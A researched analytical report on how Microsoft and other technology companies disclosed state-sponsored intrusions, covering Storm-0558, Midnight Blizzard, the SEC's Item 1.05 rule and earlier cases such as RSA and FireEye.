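The hackers used this access sparingly. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts compromised, with at least 391 of those accounts in the United States. The victims included the State and Commerce Departments, four foreign government entities, three think tanks and four educational institutions. The hackers read the mail of Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

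Several of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing in June 2023. Microsoft thought the hackers had deliberately limited their targets, weighing what they wanted against the risk of detection. That fits an intelligence service seeking specific information, and it also means the small number of victims is a poor measure of how serious the key theft was.

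The Board reported a link to Operation Aurora that is narrower than later summaries suggest. After Microsoft's disclosure, Google's threat analysts linked "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the group that had attacked Google in 2009, and to the 2011 theft from the security company RSA, in which hackers took the secret keys behind the login codes of tens of millions of SecurID devices. The Board's report does not set out Google's evidence. The resemblance is still striking, because the Aurora group had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept the keys for login cookies. Microsoft's posts did not mention Aurora, and its view that Storm-0558 was a distinct group doesn't rule out the connection.

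If Google is right, the same people had been trying to steal login secrets for more than a decade. The Board held this history against Microsoft because it found that every other major cloud provider had worked to protect its login systems against this kind of theft after Aurora and RSA. Google had redesigned its tokens so that its systems could check whether Google had issued them. With such a check, Microsoft could have rejected the forged tokens.

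### Why Microsoft could not keep it secret

The State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi" alert fired on 16 June 2023. Earlier alerts had been false alarms, and the security team rated this event as only moderate, but it investigated anyway. State's staff had built the alert on a premium log, drawing on three years' experience of unusual access to mailboxes. Paying for the log would not have been enough by itself, since the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in any detail.

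Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen genuine tokens from infected devices. On 26 June it discovered that they were making their own. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how they could have got the key, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. On 27 June it gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in its senior leaders and board of directors two weeks before it told the public.

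By then the US government had its own evidence. On 21 June it had used legal process to obtain a copy of a rented server the hackers worked from. CISA later reproduced the email theft in a test, except for the forgery, which required the stolen key. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was collecting phones and other devices from victims in Britain because of Microsoft's early, mistaken theory.

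So Microsoft couldn't have hidden the intrusion for long, but nobody else could establish its extent. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and organisations without the premium licence had no record of the period when the hackers were reading their mail. Microsoft switched the logging on for them, but that captured only later activity. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but records it supplied later showed access on 6 June. When Commerce asked for the internal logs behind Microsoft's conclusions, Microsoft handed over only some.

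### The July posts

Microsoft published two posts on 11 July. In the more technical one, it wrote that a "China-based threat actor" had used an "acquired" consumer key to forge tokens, and that a "token validation issue" had let the attacker into enterprise mail. Microsoft said that it had blocked the attack and that customers didn't need to do anything. It also said that "customer reported information" had prompted its investigation, but it didn't disclose that the customer was the State Department or that the alert depended on a log most customers didn't have.

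In the companion post, *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity* (2023), Microsoft explained its disclosure by saying that it and others had called for transparency about cyber incidents, and that it was sharing the details "to benefit the industry".

These posts disclosed the intrusion but gave few details about its consequences. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that Microsoft had not said how many government agencies the hackers had reached, how much email they had exposed or how many accounts were involved. Reporters were already citing unnamed sources who said the State Department might be among the targets.

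On 14 July Microsoft added a much fuller analysis for security specialists. It listed nearly forty internet addresses the hackers had used, explained how to recognise their servers, described their scripts and published the digital fingerprint of the stolen key. Microsoft also admitted that "a validation error in Microsoft code" had made the forgery possible.

Most of Microsoft's July account has proved accurate. The Cyber Safety Review Board confirmed the forged tokens, the consumer key and the validation flaw. Microsoft's account of when it disabled the key is probably more accurate than the Board's. The Board says in one place that Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, which would be two days before Microsoft realised that the hackers were using it. Microsoft said it blocked the key on 27 June and replaced it on 29 June. Wiz compared archived copies of the public key list and found that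 the 2016 key disappeared between 27 June and 5 July, which supports Microsoft's account.

Several other claims were less reliable, and most of the errors made the incident look smaller or better understood than it was.

| Microsoft's claim in July 2023 | What later emerged |
|---|---|
| The hackers reached about 25 organisations | The Board counted 22 |
| They also reached "a small number" of related consumer accounts | 503 personal accounts |
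| Access began on 15 May | It may have begun earlier, since Microsoft normally kept the logs for only 30 days |
| Anyone Microsoft had not contacted was apparently unaffected | Microsoft was still notifying victims in Britain on 14 July |
| Microsoft had identified the root cause | Nine months later it did not know how the hackers had got the key |

The phrase "a small number" is hard to excuse as an early estimate. Microsoft had given the FBI a list of affected American accounts the day before, so it must have had a fair idea of the total. The claim about the root cause contradicts Microsoft's statement in the same post that how the hackers acquired the key was "a matter of ongoing investigation". Perhaps "root cause" meant the validation flaw. But that flaw explains only what the key could open, so the claim would have falsely reassured a customer wondering whether the hackers could steal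 another key.

### What outsiders found missing

On 21 July Wiz showed that Microsoft's July posts had understated what the key could do. Microsoft had reported that the hackers used forged tokens only for Outlook.com and the web version of Outlook for organisations. Wiz's researchers matched the published fingerprint to a key on Microsoft's public lists and worked out which other applications accepted it. These included SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, when people used them with personal accounts, and other companies' applications with a "login with Microsoft" button. Enterprise accounts were also at risk in applications whose developers had left out the same check as Microsoft's email team.

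Wiz did not claim that the hackers had used the key on any of these services, but it pointed out that most application owners couldn't check, because few logged which key had signed each token. It also disagreed with Microsoft's advice that customers need not act, warning that applications with their own copy of the key list might keep accepting the stolen key until someone refreshed that copy. Wiz sells cloud security and had a commercial interest in alarming findings, but Microsoft's staff helped it check the technical details before publication. The Cyber Safety Review Board later agreed that the hackers could have used the key on other Microsoft and third-party applications, although Microsoft was confident from its logs that they hadn't.

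CISA also reviewed Microsoft's public statements and wanted more clarity about how far the damage could have spread. According to the Board, CISA noted gaps about what else the stolen key let the hackers do, how Microsoft responded, and whether the hackers could have reached internal servers or more keys. A CISA official sat on the Board, so the Board's report isn't an entirely independent account of that criticism. But Wiz noticed the same gap about the scope of the key.

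### The crash dump

On 6 September Microsoft published an apparent explanation for the theft. It wrote that the system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a copy of the computer's memory that engineers use to diagnose the failure. The dump should not have contained the key, but a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, had let it in. Engineers then moved the dump from Microsoft's isolated production network to a debugging area on its corporate network, and the company's scanners failed to detect the key. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to that area.

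Microsoft said it had no logs showing the hackers copying the dump, because it did not keep logs long enough. It called the theft of the dump "the most probable mechanism by which the actor acquired the key". It also said it had finished its technical investigation and corrected the bugs involved.

The post had some basis in fact. Microsoft later told the Board that Storm-0558 had been inside its corporate network between April and August 2021. The hackers had apparently infected the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications firm that Microsoft bought in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer's account access to its own network. Once inside, the hackers looked for documents about login systems and may well have stolen the key, although Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions.

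Microsoft's claim that the key had been in a dump was unsupported. It had worked out that a key could in theory end up in one, but it had never found a dump containing this key, and no log showed that one had existed. Yet the post presented the key's presence in the dump as something the investigation had "found", and expressed doubt only about whether the hackers had copied the file. Because the post expressed no doubt about the dump itself, a reader could accept its caveat and still believe that Microsoft knew how the key had escaped.

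Specialists believed Microsoft's crash dump explanation. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised the company's "high level of transparency", listed the key's presence in the crash dump among the newly revealed facts, and advised other companies to delete their crash dumps regularly. Even so, its first unanswered question was whether Storm-0558 had really acquired the key this way. Wiz expected nobody would ever know for certain, since Microsoft said it had finished investigating. It also asked when the hackers had taken over the engineer's account and whether other keys had leaked in the same way. If the hackers had stolen the key soon after the crash, Wiz pointed out, they could have been using it for two years before the State Department noticed.

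Microsoft had not finished its investigation. In March 2024, it told the Board that it was still working on its hypotheses.

### Six months to a correction

Microsoft realised soon after publication that the post was wrong. A few weeks before the post appeared, the Homeland Security Secretary had asked the Cyber Safety Review Board to review the intrusion. The Board learned of the error when it interviewed Microsoft in November 2023. Microsoft said then that it was considering an updated post but had not made a decision. Early in the review, it also told the Board that the errors were "not material".

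The Board kept asking, and in one written reply Microsoft said that explaining how it was considering an update "would entail disclosure of attorney-client privileged information", meaning confidential communications with its lawyers. It added that it would wait until the investigation was complete to decide whether to update the post. On 5 March 2024 it told the Board that an update would appear "in the near future". Microsoft published the correction on 12 March, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

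The reply about privilege suggests that Microsoft's lawyers were advising on whether and how to correct the post. That would be normal for a company facing a government review and possible lawsuits, and it doesn't prove that they advised delay. The dates are stronger evidence about the delay, because Microsoft knew about the error for most of the six months and acted only after repeated questions from the Board, which was about to publish its report. The Board clearly thought its questions had forced the correction, and Microsoft's account doesn't suggest another reason for the timing.

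The correction was accurate but grudging. Microsoft placed it above the original text and introduced it as part of its "continued commitment to transparency and trust". It admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It now said the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure network, not whether the key could get into one. The September post had called moving the dump "consistent with our standard debugging processes", but Microsoft now said it had only meant that nothing prohibited the move at the time.

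Microsoft did not tell readers that it had known about the mistake for months. Its "leading hypothesis" was still that errors had let the key leave the secure network, and that the hackers had found it in a debugging area through an engineer's account. This fits poorly with the Board's report, which says Microsoft had concluded that the crash dump was no more probable than other explanations. By dropping only the crash dump, Microsoft could correct its account while still giving the impression that it knew roughly what had happened.

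### Did the error matter?

Microsoft had an argument that its correction about how the key was stolen in 2021 was not material. The correction did not change the number of victims, what the hackers read or when they read it, and no customer had to do anything differently. The company had already replaced the stolen key and moved its consumer keys to a more secure store.

The Cyber Safety Review Board rejected this, and it had the better argument. A company that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't be sure that it has closed the hole or that the thieves took only one key. The Board said that the loss of a key by unknown means was "far more significant" than a loss with a known cause, and that customers had relied on Microsoft's account when judging the risk of using its cloud. Microsoft had also listed in September the bugs it had fixed as a result of its findings. If the findings were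 wrong, those fixes might have had nothing to do with the theft.

The Board listed the late correction among its seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It recommended that cloud providers not only report state intrusions to the government but also tell agencies and customers what they know and don't know, and promptly correct significant errors in their public statements. It also recommended that they register every vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, even when customers have nothing to install. Cloud companies often leave such flaws out, which makes it hard for customers to judge how much they depend on a provider for their security.

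Microsoft did not contest any of this in public. In written testimony for a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on 13 June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for each issue the Board had raised (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). He repeated this in person. According to the hearing record (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*), he said he had agreed with Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to respond to the report without defensiveness, and that he had apologised to people affected. He committed Microsoft to all 16 recommendations that applied to it. Since the late correction was one of the Board's findings, accepting every finding amounted to withdrawing the claim that the errors were "not material", though he did not say so in his opening statement.

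Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, credited Microsoft with cooperating with the Board but said it had been slow to be fully open with the public, above all about how the hackers got the key, which he noted nobody yet knew. That morning he had read a ProPublica investigation into Microsoft's handling of an earlier security flaw, which Russian hackers exploited in the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and he wondered whether he could rely on the company to be transparent at all. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described Smith as at times accepting responsibility while deflecting criticism. Smith also asked the government to impose consequences on state hackers, a reasonable request that shifted some of the attention from Microsoft to Beijing.

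### What was voluntary

Microsoft chose the date of its first post but had little choice about whether to publish one. It had good reason to wait until 3 July, when it blocked the last use of the key, because an earlier announcement would have warned the hackers while they could still get into some mailboxes. It spent at least some of the following week notifying victims. The Cyber Safety Review Board mentions no law that required the public post, so the announcement was legally voluntary, but outside pressure is enough to explain it without any special commitment to openness.

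Microsoft had much more choice about naming China. A day later, CISA and the FBI attributed the same intrusion to "APT actors", a general term for skilled and persistent hackers, and Microsoft could have done the same. It named the country even though it did business there. Its first posts, on 11 July, also went further than its evidence allowed. They said the group was based in China, without the "moderate confidence" qualifier that Microsoft added three days later. Microsoft seems to have become more confident since then. In August 2024 it renamed the group Antique Typhoon, using the label it reserves for Chinese state groups. Microsoft risked less by naming China publicly because its notices to affected organisations already described Storm-0558 as affiliated with China, and any recipient could have passed one to a reporter.

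The technical detail is the best evidence that Microsoft was willing to disclose. Nobody forced it to publish the hackers' IP addresses or the fingerprint of its own stolen key, and the fingerprint allowed Wiz to show that the key was more powerful than Microsoft had implied. A company interested only in its reputation would have left the fingerprint out. Microsoft also had an interest in being seen to investigate well, and it sells threat intelligence, but outsiders could use the information whatever the motive.

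Microsoft named the Commerce Department without warning, which shows that a voluntary disclosure can harm someone else. The Board dates this to 11 July, but neither of Microsoft's two posts from that day names Commerce in the version Microsoft has kept online, so the Board may have meant another statement or an earlier version. The companion post claimed that Microsoft was sharing the details "in coordination with customers". Naming the customer told the public more, but the information was arguably the customer's to release, and a government department dealing with Chinese espionage might have wanted a day to prepare.

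The September post was also voluntary, since no rule required Microsoft to explain how the key was stolen. It shows the risk of giving a company credit for disclosing more than it must. Microsoft could truthfully have written that it did not know how the theft happened, which would have met the standard the Board later recommended. Instead, it presented a complete explanation, and when that explanation proved unsupported, it took a government inquiry to get it corrected.

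Microsoft also stopped charging extra for detailed logs. The Board wrote that Microsoft had sold them as a paid extra "until recently" but gave no reason for the change. It followed an intrusion that State had detected using a log most victims lacked, which left Microsoft to explain why customers had to pay more for a basic means of detection. The Board wanted all cloud providers to go further by giving customers free logs of every access to their business data, including access by the provider itself, and keeping those logs for at least six months.

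## Why did Microsoft report the Midnight Blizzard intrusion within a week?

By January 2024 Microsoft had known for months that its published explanation of the Storm-0558 key theft was unsupported, but had not corrected it. On 12 January its security team found that a different group of hackers, this time Russian, had been reading its senior leaders' email, and Microsoft announced the intrusion seven days later. The Cyber Safety Review Board was reviewing the company throughout, so outside scrutiny alone can't explain why Microsoft announced the intrusion so much faster than it corrected its explanation. One change was a new US securities rule on cyber incidents, which had come into force 25 days before Microsoft detected the Russian intrusion.

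### From a test account to the leaders' mailboxes

The hackers started in late November 2023 with an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that ran no live services. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), a technical post of 25 January, describes what they did next, as does Infosecurity Magazine's report on the post, *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise*. The hackers took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on someone's data without knowing their password. The hackers then created a new user account, used it to approve malicious applications of their own, and used the old test application to give these a role that gave access to mailboxes.

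Microsoft found that Midnight Blizzard had initially searched the mailboxes for information about itself, which would explain the group's interest in the cybersecurity staff.

Microsoft had promised to close this kind of gap. On the day of the announcement, Robison (2024) pointed out in *Microsoft says senior leadership team emails accessed in 'nation-state' hack* that Microsoft had said in 2021 it was auditing unused privileged accounts and removing access they didn't need. Microsoft may have been right that no vulnerability in its products caused the attack, but the cause was a lapse in how it ran its own systems. It partly admitted this in January by promising to apply its current security standards to old systems even where that would disrupt its business.

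### The four-day clock

Companies listed in the United States must report certain events on Form 8-K between their regular financial reports. In July 2023, two weeks after Microsoft's first posts about Storm-0558, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, added Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents. Most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023, according to *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024), a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

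The rule gives a company four business days to report an intrusion, starting when it decides the incident is material, not when it detects the intrusion. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its impact. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must say so in the filing and amend it within four business days of finding out.

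An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. If only money counted, the rule would rarely catch a theft of email from a company worth nearly $3 trillion, as Microsoft was at the time. But the SEC told companies to consider more than money when it adopted the rule. They should also weigh harm to their reputation, their competitiveness and their relationships with customers, and the chance of lawsuits or official investigations. On those factors the Midnight Blizzard intrusion was at least a borderline case. A foreign intelligence service had read the mail of the company's leaders while a government board was already examining its security. (The rule applies only to companies that report to the SEC, so it wouldn't reach a privately owned AI developer.)

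### Filing without a finding

Microsoft reported the intrusion under Item 1.05 on 19 January. Its *Form 8-K* (2024) said that the incident had not had a material impact on the company's operations, and that Microsoft had "not yet determined" whether it was reasonably likely to affect its finances. The filing did not state that the incident was material.

Microsoft seems to have filed before it had to. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that the duty to report begins only once a company has decided that an incident is material. Alternatively, Microsoft may already have decided that the intrusion was material, since a company can do so before it knows what the effects will be. Microsoft's wording would also fit that. The form gives 17 January as the date of the earliest event reported, but doesn't explain what happened then. The hackers got in during November, and Microsoft detected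 them on 12 January and published on the 19th, so the 17th may be the day it decided to report. In that case it had until 23 January.

If the SEC's four-business-day deadline had run from detection, 19 January would have been the last day allowed, because Microsoft detected the intrusion on Friday the 12th and the following Monday was a public holiday. The timing may be a coincidence, but a cautious lawyer would have advised disclosing by then because the rule was only a month old and the SEC might later have argued that Microsoft should have recognised the importance of the intrusion immediately.

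The lawyers' influence is easier to see in how Microsoft divided its disclosure. It put a short account under Item 1.05 and attached the blog post as an exhibit under another item. A provision of US securities law called Section 18 makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements in documents they file. Microsoft specified that the blog post was not "filed" in that sense, although general rules against fraud still applied to it. Microsoft used the same arrangement in its March amendment, *Form 8-K/A* (2024).

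| Date | In the Item 1.05 text | Only in the attached blog post |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | A "nation-state associated threat actor" had taken email from leaders and staff; Microsoft had cut off its access to the mailboxes by about 13 January | The group's name and its Russian sponsorship; how it got in; the lack of evidence that it had reached source code or AI systems |
| 8 March | The hackers had used stolen information to get, or try to get, into source code repositories and internal systems; the attack was continuing | The group's name and its Russian sponsorship; the theft of secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft; a rise of up to tenfold in some attacks during February |

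Microsoft therefore named Russia only in the part of the disclosure where it faced less legal risk. Even if the securities rule required the report, it did not require Microsoft to name a country, so the attribution was voluntary.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells servers and cloud services, made a similar filing on 24 January 2024 about an intrusion by the same group. According to its *Form 8-K* (2024), the company was notified on 12 December 2023 that hackers it believed to be Midnight Blizzard had got into its cloud email. They had been copying data from a small percentage of its mailboxes since May. The company thought the incident was probably related to a theft of SharePoint files that it had learned about in June 2023 and judged not to be material. It hadn't found the email intrusion material either, but, like Microsoft, it filed under Item 1.05.

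Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) was slower to disclose its breach than press reports suggested. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained*, wrote for the Associated Press that HPE had learned of the breach two weeks before its filing, at about the time Microsoft discovered its own. By HPE's own account, it had known for six weeks. HPE would not tell the Associated Press who had notified it. The "earliest event" date on its form is 19 January, the day of Microsoft's announcement, which suggests that Microsoft's disclosure may have prompted HPE's, although HPE gave no reason for the timing.

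Paul, Weiss observed that in the rule's first five months many companies reporting under Item 1.05 had not yet determined whether the incident was material. On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, which covers other events, and to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found material (Gerding 2024, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*). He argued that investors might otherwise mistake minor incidents for serious ones, but added that he valued voluntary disclosures and did not want to discourage them.

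Gerding's statement had no legal force and didn't make the earlier filings improper, since the text of Item 1.05 doesn't expressly forbid voluntary use. He said that a company should still file under Item 1.05 if an incident is so significant that the company judges it material before it can measure the impact, as Microsoft may have done. The company should state that it hasn't determined the impact and amend the report later. A company that hadn't yet decided whether an incident was material would now use Item 8.01, but would still have to decide without unreasonable delay. Eight weeks after detection, Microsoft was still reporting that it had not determined that the intrusion was reasonably likely to affect its finances.

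### "No evidence" of access to source code

Microsoft wrote in its January post that there was "no evidence" to date that the hackers had reached customers' environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. On 8 March it reported that they had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

Whether the first statement was false depends on when the hackers reached the code, and Microsoft has said only when it learned that they had. In March it wrote that it had seen the evidence "in recent weeks", and in the amended filing that it had made the finding since its January report. The hackers probably reached the code after the first post, because they needed time to search the stolen mail for passwords and keys, and they stepped up their attacks in February. But they had been inside since November and could have used a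 stolen password before Microsoft locked them out of the mailboxes. If so, the January statement accurately described the evidence at the time but wrongly implied that the hackers had not reached the code.

Nothing Microsoft has published suggests that it had contrary evidence on 19 January, so the statement was fair given what the company then knew. The crash dump post was a different sort of error, because there Microsoft asserted something it had never found. But the reassurance was premature, since the investigation was a week old and the hackers had been inside for about seven weeks. Microsoft told investors in the filing that its account of the stolen email rested on "preliminary analysis", but left that phrase out of the blog post, which far more people would read.

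The reassurance also missed the main danger. Emails between a software company and its customers often contain passwords and keys, because people send them when they need technical help. Microsoft wrote in its January post that the hackers had apparently not entered any customer's environment, but did not warn that they might have the means to do so. It could have told customers that it was checking the stolen mail for their secrets, but it only promised to notify them "if any action is required".

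Microsoft's March assurance was narrower than its January one. The company said it had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems", which leaves out systems that customers run themselves. It also no longer mentioned AI systems. That omission isn't evidence that anyone reached them, but readers could not tell whether the January assurance about them still held.

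Security specialists wanted more detail. In January Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne wrote that Microsoft "owes all of us a much more detailed description", according to Robison, and Microsoft's technical post six days later met some of that demand. In March a Microsoft spokesman would not describe the source code the hackers had accessed. Microsoft had also declined to say how many accounts were compromised, beyond "a very small percentage", which at a company of its size could mean hundreds. Amit Yoran, the chief executive of the security company Tenable, told Bajak that Microsoft's "misleading statements purposely obfuscate the whole truth". Stamos and Yoran both worked for companies that sell security products, as Microsoft does, and Yoran offered no evidence of intent, but their complaint about missing detail was fair.

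Microsoft corrected its account within seven weeks, compared with six months for the crash dump, and nobody is known to have forced it to. But using Item 1.05 in January had partly committed it to updating its report. A company that leaves information out of a report under that item must add it within four business days of learning it. If Microsoft's lawyers thought this rule applied, the company had to disclose the news about source code in March, and only telling the public about the customers' secrets was voluntary.

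### What the stolen emails meant for customers

Some of those customers were federal agencies. CISA issued an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies on 2 April 2024 and made it public on 11 April. *ED 24-02* (2024) describes the theft of correspondence between the agencies and Microsoft as "a grave and unacceptable risk" and reports that the hackers were using login details from the emails to get, or try to get, into customers' systems.

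Each affected agency had to work out what the stolen emails contained and analyse the consequences by 30 April. If it knew or suspected that the hackers had a working password, token or key, it had to act immediately, then reset the credentials in the associated applications and check the logs for signs of misuse. Agencies had to report their progress by 8 April and again by 1 May, with weekly updates if necessary.

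The agencies depended on Microsoft for most of this. Microsoft and CISA had notified every agency whose email they knew the hackers had taken. For emails that contained login secrets, Microsoft promised to send the agencies metadata, which describes a message but doesn't include its text, and CISA was to explain how to retrieve the contents. CISA said it had first issued the directive only to the agencies partly because they relied on Microsoft's notifications.

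Neither of Microsoft's public posts mentioned that the hackers had taken government correspondence. CISA officially confirmed this to the public three months after Microsoft detected the intrusion. CISA (2024) also noted in its alert that the theft might have affected organisations outside the government. Its directive couldn't bind them, so they had to rely on private messages that Microsoft sent as it worked through the stolen mail.

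### Why so fast?

Legal caution is the best explanation for the filing. The new rule was in force, its boundaries were untested and the penalty for misjudging materiality was unclear, so reporting early was safer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's filing supports this explanation. The company had not been through a breach like Storm-0558 and was not under review by a government board, yet it also reported a Midnight Blizzard intrusion under Item 1.05 without finding it material. It may have been following Microsoft's example, but apart from being attacked by the same group, the obvious thing the two companies had in common was the rule.

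The rule does less to explain the speed, since Hewlett Packard Enterprise took six weeks under it. The earlier Storm-0558 intrusion probably accounts for much of the difference. Microsoft had already disappointed the Cyber Safety Review Board over the crash dump, and the Board was still drafting its report. Microsoft would have found it very hard to explain its silence if officials had learned from someone else that Russian hackers had read its leaders' mail. It also could not have expected to keep the intrusion secret, because by 19 January it had notified law enforcement and was notifying regulators and the employees whose mail the hackers had read.

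Microsoft attributed the disclosure to its "ongoing commitment to responsible transparency as recently affirmed in our Secure Future Initiative", a security programme it had announced in late 2023, after Storm-0558. It did not define the phrase in the post. Some of what it published fits the promise, including the name of the group and the technical guidance of 25 January, which no securities rule required. But during the same weeks, Microsoft left the crash dump post uncorrected. A general commitment to transparency should have led it to correct that post too, so it can't be the main reason Microsoft disclosed the Midnight Blizzard intrusion.

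The need to warn customers doesn't explain the first announcement either, because Microsoft didn't warn customers in it. It does help explain the March update, since by then the hackers were trying to use the secrets they had stolen. But Microsoft was already contacting affected customers privately, so the public post mainly helped those Microsoft hadn't yet identified.

Most likely, the new rule gave Microsoft a deadline, and the Storm-0558 affair made its leaders unwilling to risk a delay. The Secure Future Initiative may have influenced how much they published. This explanation rests on dates and wording, not on any insider's account, and the factors' order of importance could easily be different.

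### The attempt to abolish Item 1.05

If the rule did matter this much, companies may behave differently without it, and its opponents have been trying to remove it since before it took effect. The SEC's two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, opposed it in 2023. Peirce argued that it exceeded the SEC's authority and would require disclosures that could help criminals. A resolution in Congress to overturn it failed. Republicans gained a majority on the Commission in 2025, and that May five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (Anagnosti and Llewellyn, 2025) summarises the petition. The associations complained that ransomware gangs were using the rule to extort victims, that public disclosure conflicted with confidential reporting to the government, and that companies struggled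 to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones. Microsoft's January filing is a fair example of the last problem.

The rule was still in force on 10 April 2026, when the same five associations asked again. Their joint letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), argued that Item 8.01 and companies' regular reports were enough to get material incidents disclosed. But Item 8.01 is voluntary, so a company could wait for its next regular report. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies publish those reports twice a year instead of quarterly. If it granted the associations' request and adopted this proposal, a company in Microsoft's position could go months without having to tell investors, although the general rules against misleading them would remain.

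The SEC had not clearly moved against Item 1.05 by late 2026. In July its agenda listed a proposal, planned for the autumn, to reform Regulation S-K, the rulebook for companies' non-financial disclosures, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*. That reform would not necessarily affect Item 1.05, which belongs to Form 8-K. On 23 November, A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) described the review of Regulation S-K as still under way. The law firm's account of the SEC's disclosure reforms covered executive pay, half-yearly reporting and lighter duties for smaller companies, but not cyber incident reporting.

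## Which other technology companies disclosed state intrusions, and which kept silent?

Google and Microsoft are known for disclosing state intrusions, so they are poor evidence of what companies usually do. RSA, FireEye, Cloudflare and F5 each announced an intrusion that they or outside investigators blamed on a state. Yahoo learned in late 2014 that hackers linked to Russia had stolen its user database, but did not announce the theft until almost two years later. Microsoft found in early 2013 that hackers had broken into its database of unfixed software flaws, and never told the public. Reuters revealed that breach after interviewing five former employees (Menn, 2017, *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013*).

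| Company | Detected | Made public | Who detected it | Whom the company blamed | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Early 2011 (RSA gave no date) | 17 March 2011 | RSA | An "Advanced Persistent Threat" | Open letter to customers |
| Microsoft | Early 2013 | October 2017 | Microsoft | Nobody | Reuters report |
| Yahoo | Late 2014 | 22 September 2016 | Yahoo | A "state-sponsored actor" | Yahoo's announcement, hours after a press leak |
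| FireEye | Not stated in its announcement | 8 December 2020 | FireEye, apparently | An unnamed nation | Blog post and securities filing |
| Cloudflare | 23 November 2023 | 1 February 2024 | Cloudflare | An unnamed nation state | Blog post |
| F5 | 9 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | Not stated | An unnamed nation state | Securities filing, after a delay the US government allowed |

None of the six named a country in its first public statement. FireEye left Russia out, although a person familiar with the incident told Fortune (2020) that investigators suspected hackers close to the Russian government. Yahoo also left Russia out, although its security team had connected the hackers to Russia two years earlier. Google in 2010 and Microsoft in 2023 and 2024 were therefore unusual in naming a country. A company that blames "a nation state" can still attribute the breach to a strong attacker without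 offending a particular government.

### Four companies that sell security

RSA's SecurID devices show employees a six-digit login code that changes about once a minute. A secret number, called the seed, determines the sequence of codes. RSA kept its customers' seeds, and hackers stole them in 2011.

In an open letter published on 17 March, RSA (2011) said its own systems had spotted the attack in progress. Art Coviello, its executive chairman, wrote that the hackers had taken "certain information" about SecurID. He gave no date beyond "recently" and didn't mention seeds. Krebs on Security (2011) quoted him as saying that the information would not allow a direct attack on customers, but might weaken SecurID "as part of a broader attack".

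The broader attack came within three months. On 6 June Coviello confirmed that hackers had used the stolen information to try to attack the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped them (Converge Digest's *RSA Comments on SecureID Breach* (2011)). IEEE Spectrum reported that RSA's customers were by then angry because SecurID seemed more vulnerable than RSA had implied, and that the company offered them new devices. The March warning was accurate, but it did not make clear to customers such as banks that someone might be able to reproduce their employees' login codes.

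Accounts differ on whether RSA had a choice. Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast* says that management could have kept quiet and hoped the thieves lacked the key needed to decrypt the data, until Coviello announced, "We are going to do the right thing." A commentator in Dark Reading's *Unless you're an RSA customer, you don't need to know more details* thought silence was impossible because RSA had to notify its commercial customers. The second account is more convincing, because banks and government agencies relied on SecurID and RSA could hardly have warned them all without the news getting out. RSA did keep the details private for a long time. According to a mailing-list post, *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, staff described the investigation to a reporter for WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* only after their ten-year non-disclosure agreements had expired.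 WIRED's article blames Chinese spies for the intrusion.

The hackers who breached FireEye stole its "red team" tools, which imitate an attacker to test a customer's defences, and could have used them against those customers. Nakashima and Marks reported that the company disclosed the breach so that its more than 9,600 customers and the rest of the industry could protect themselves. According to MSSP Alert, FireEye also made a securities filing, and CISA warned about the tools.

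Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, wrote in a post excerpted by Boing Boing (2020) that the attack differed from the tens of thousands of incidents the company had handled. That claim suited a security firm that had just failed to protect itself, but FBI official Matt Gorham agreed that the hackers' sophistication was consistent with a nation state (RFE/RL's *U.S. Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Hit By 'Nation-State' Attack, Russia Suspected* (2020)). FireEye's shares still fell by as much as 9.8%.

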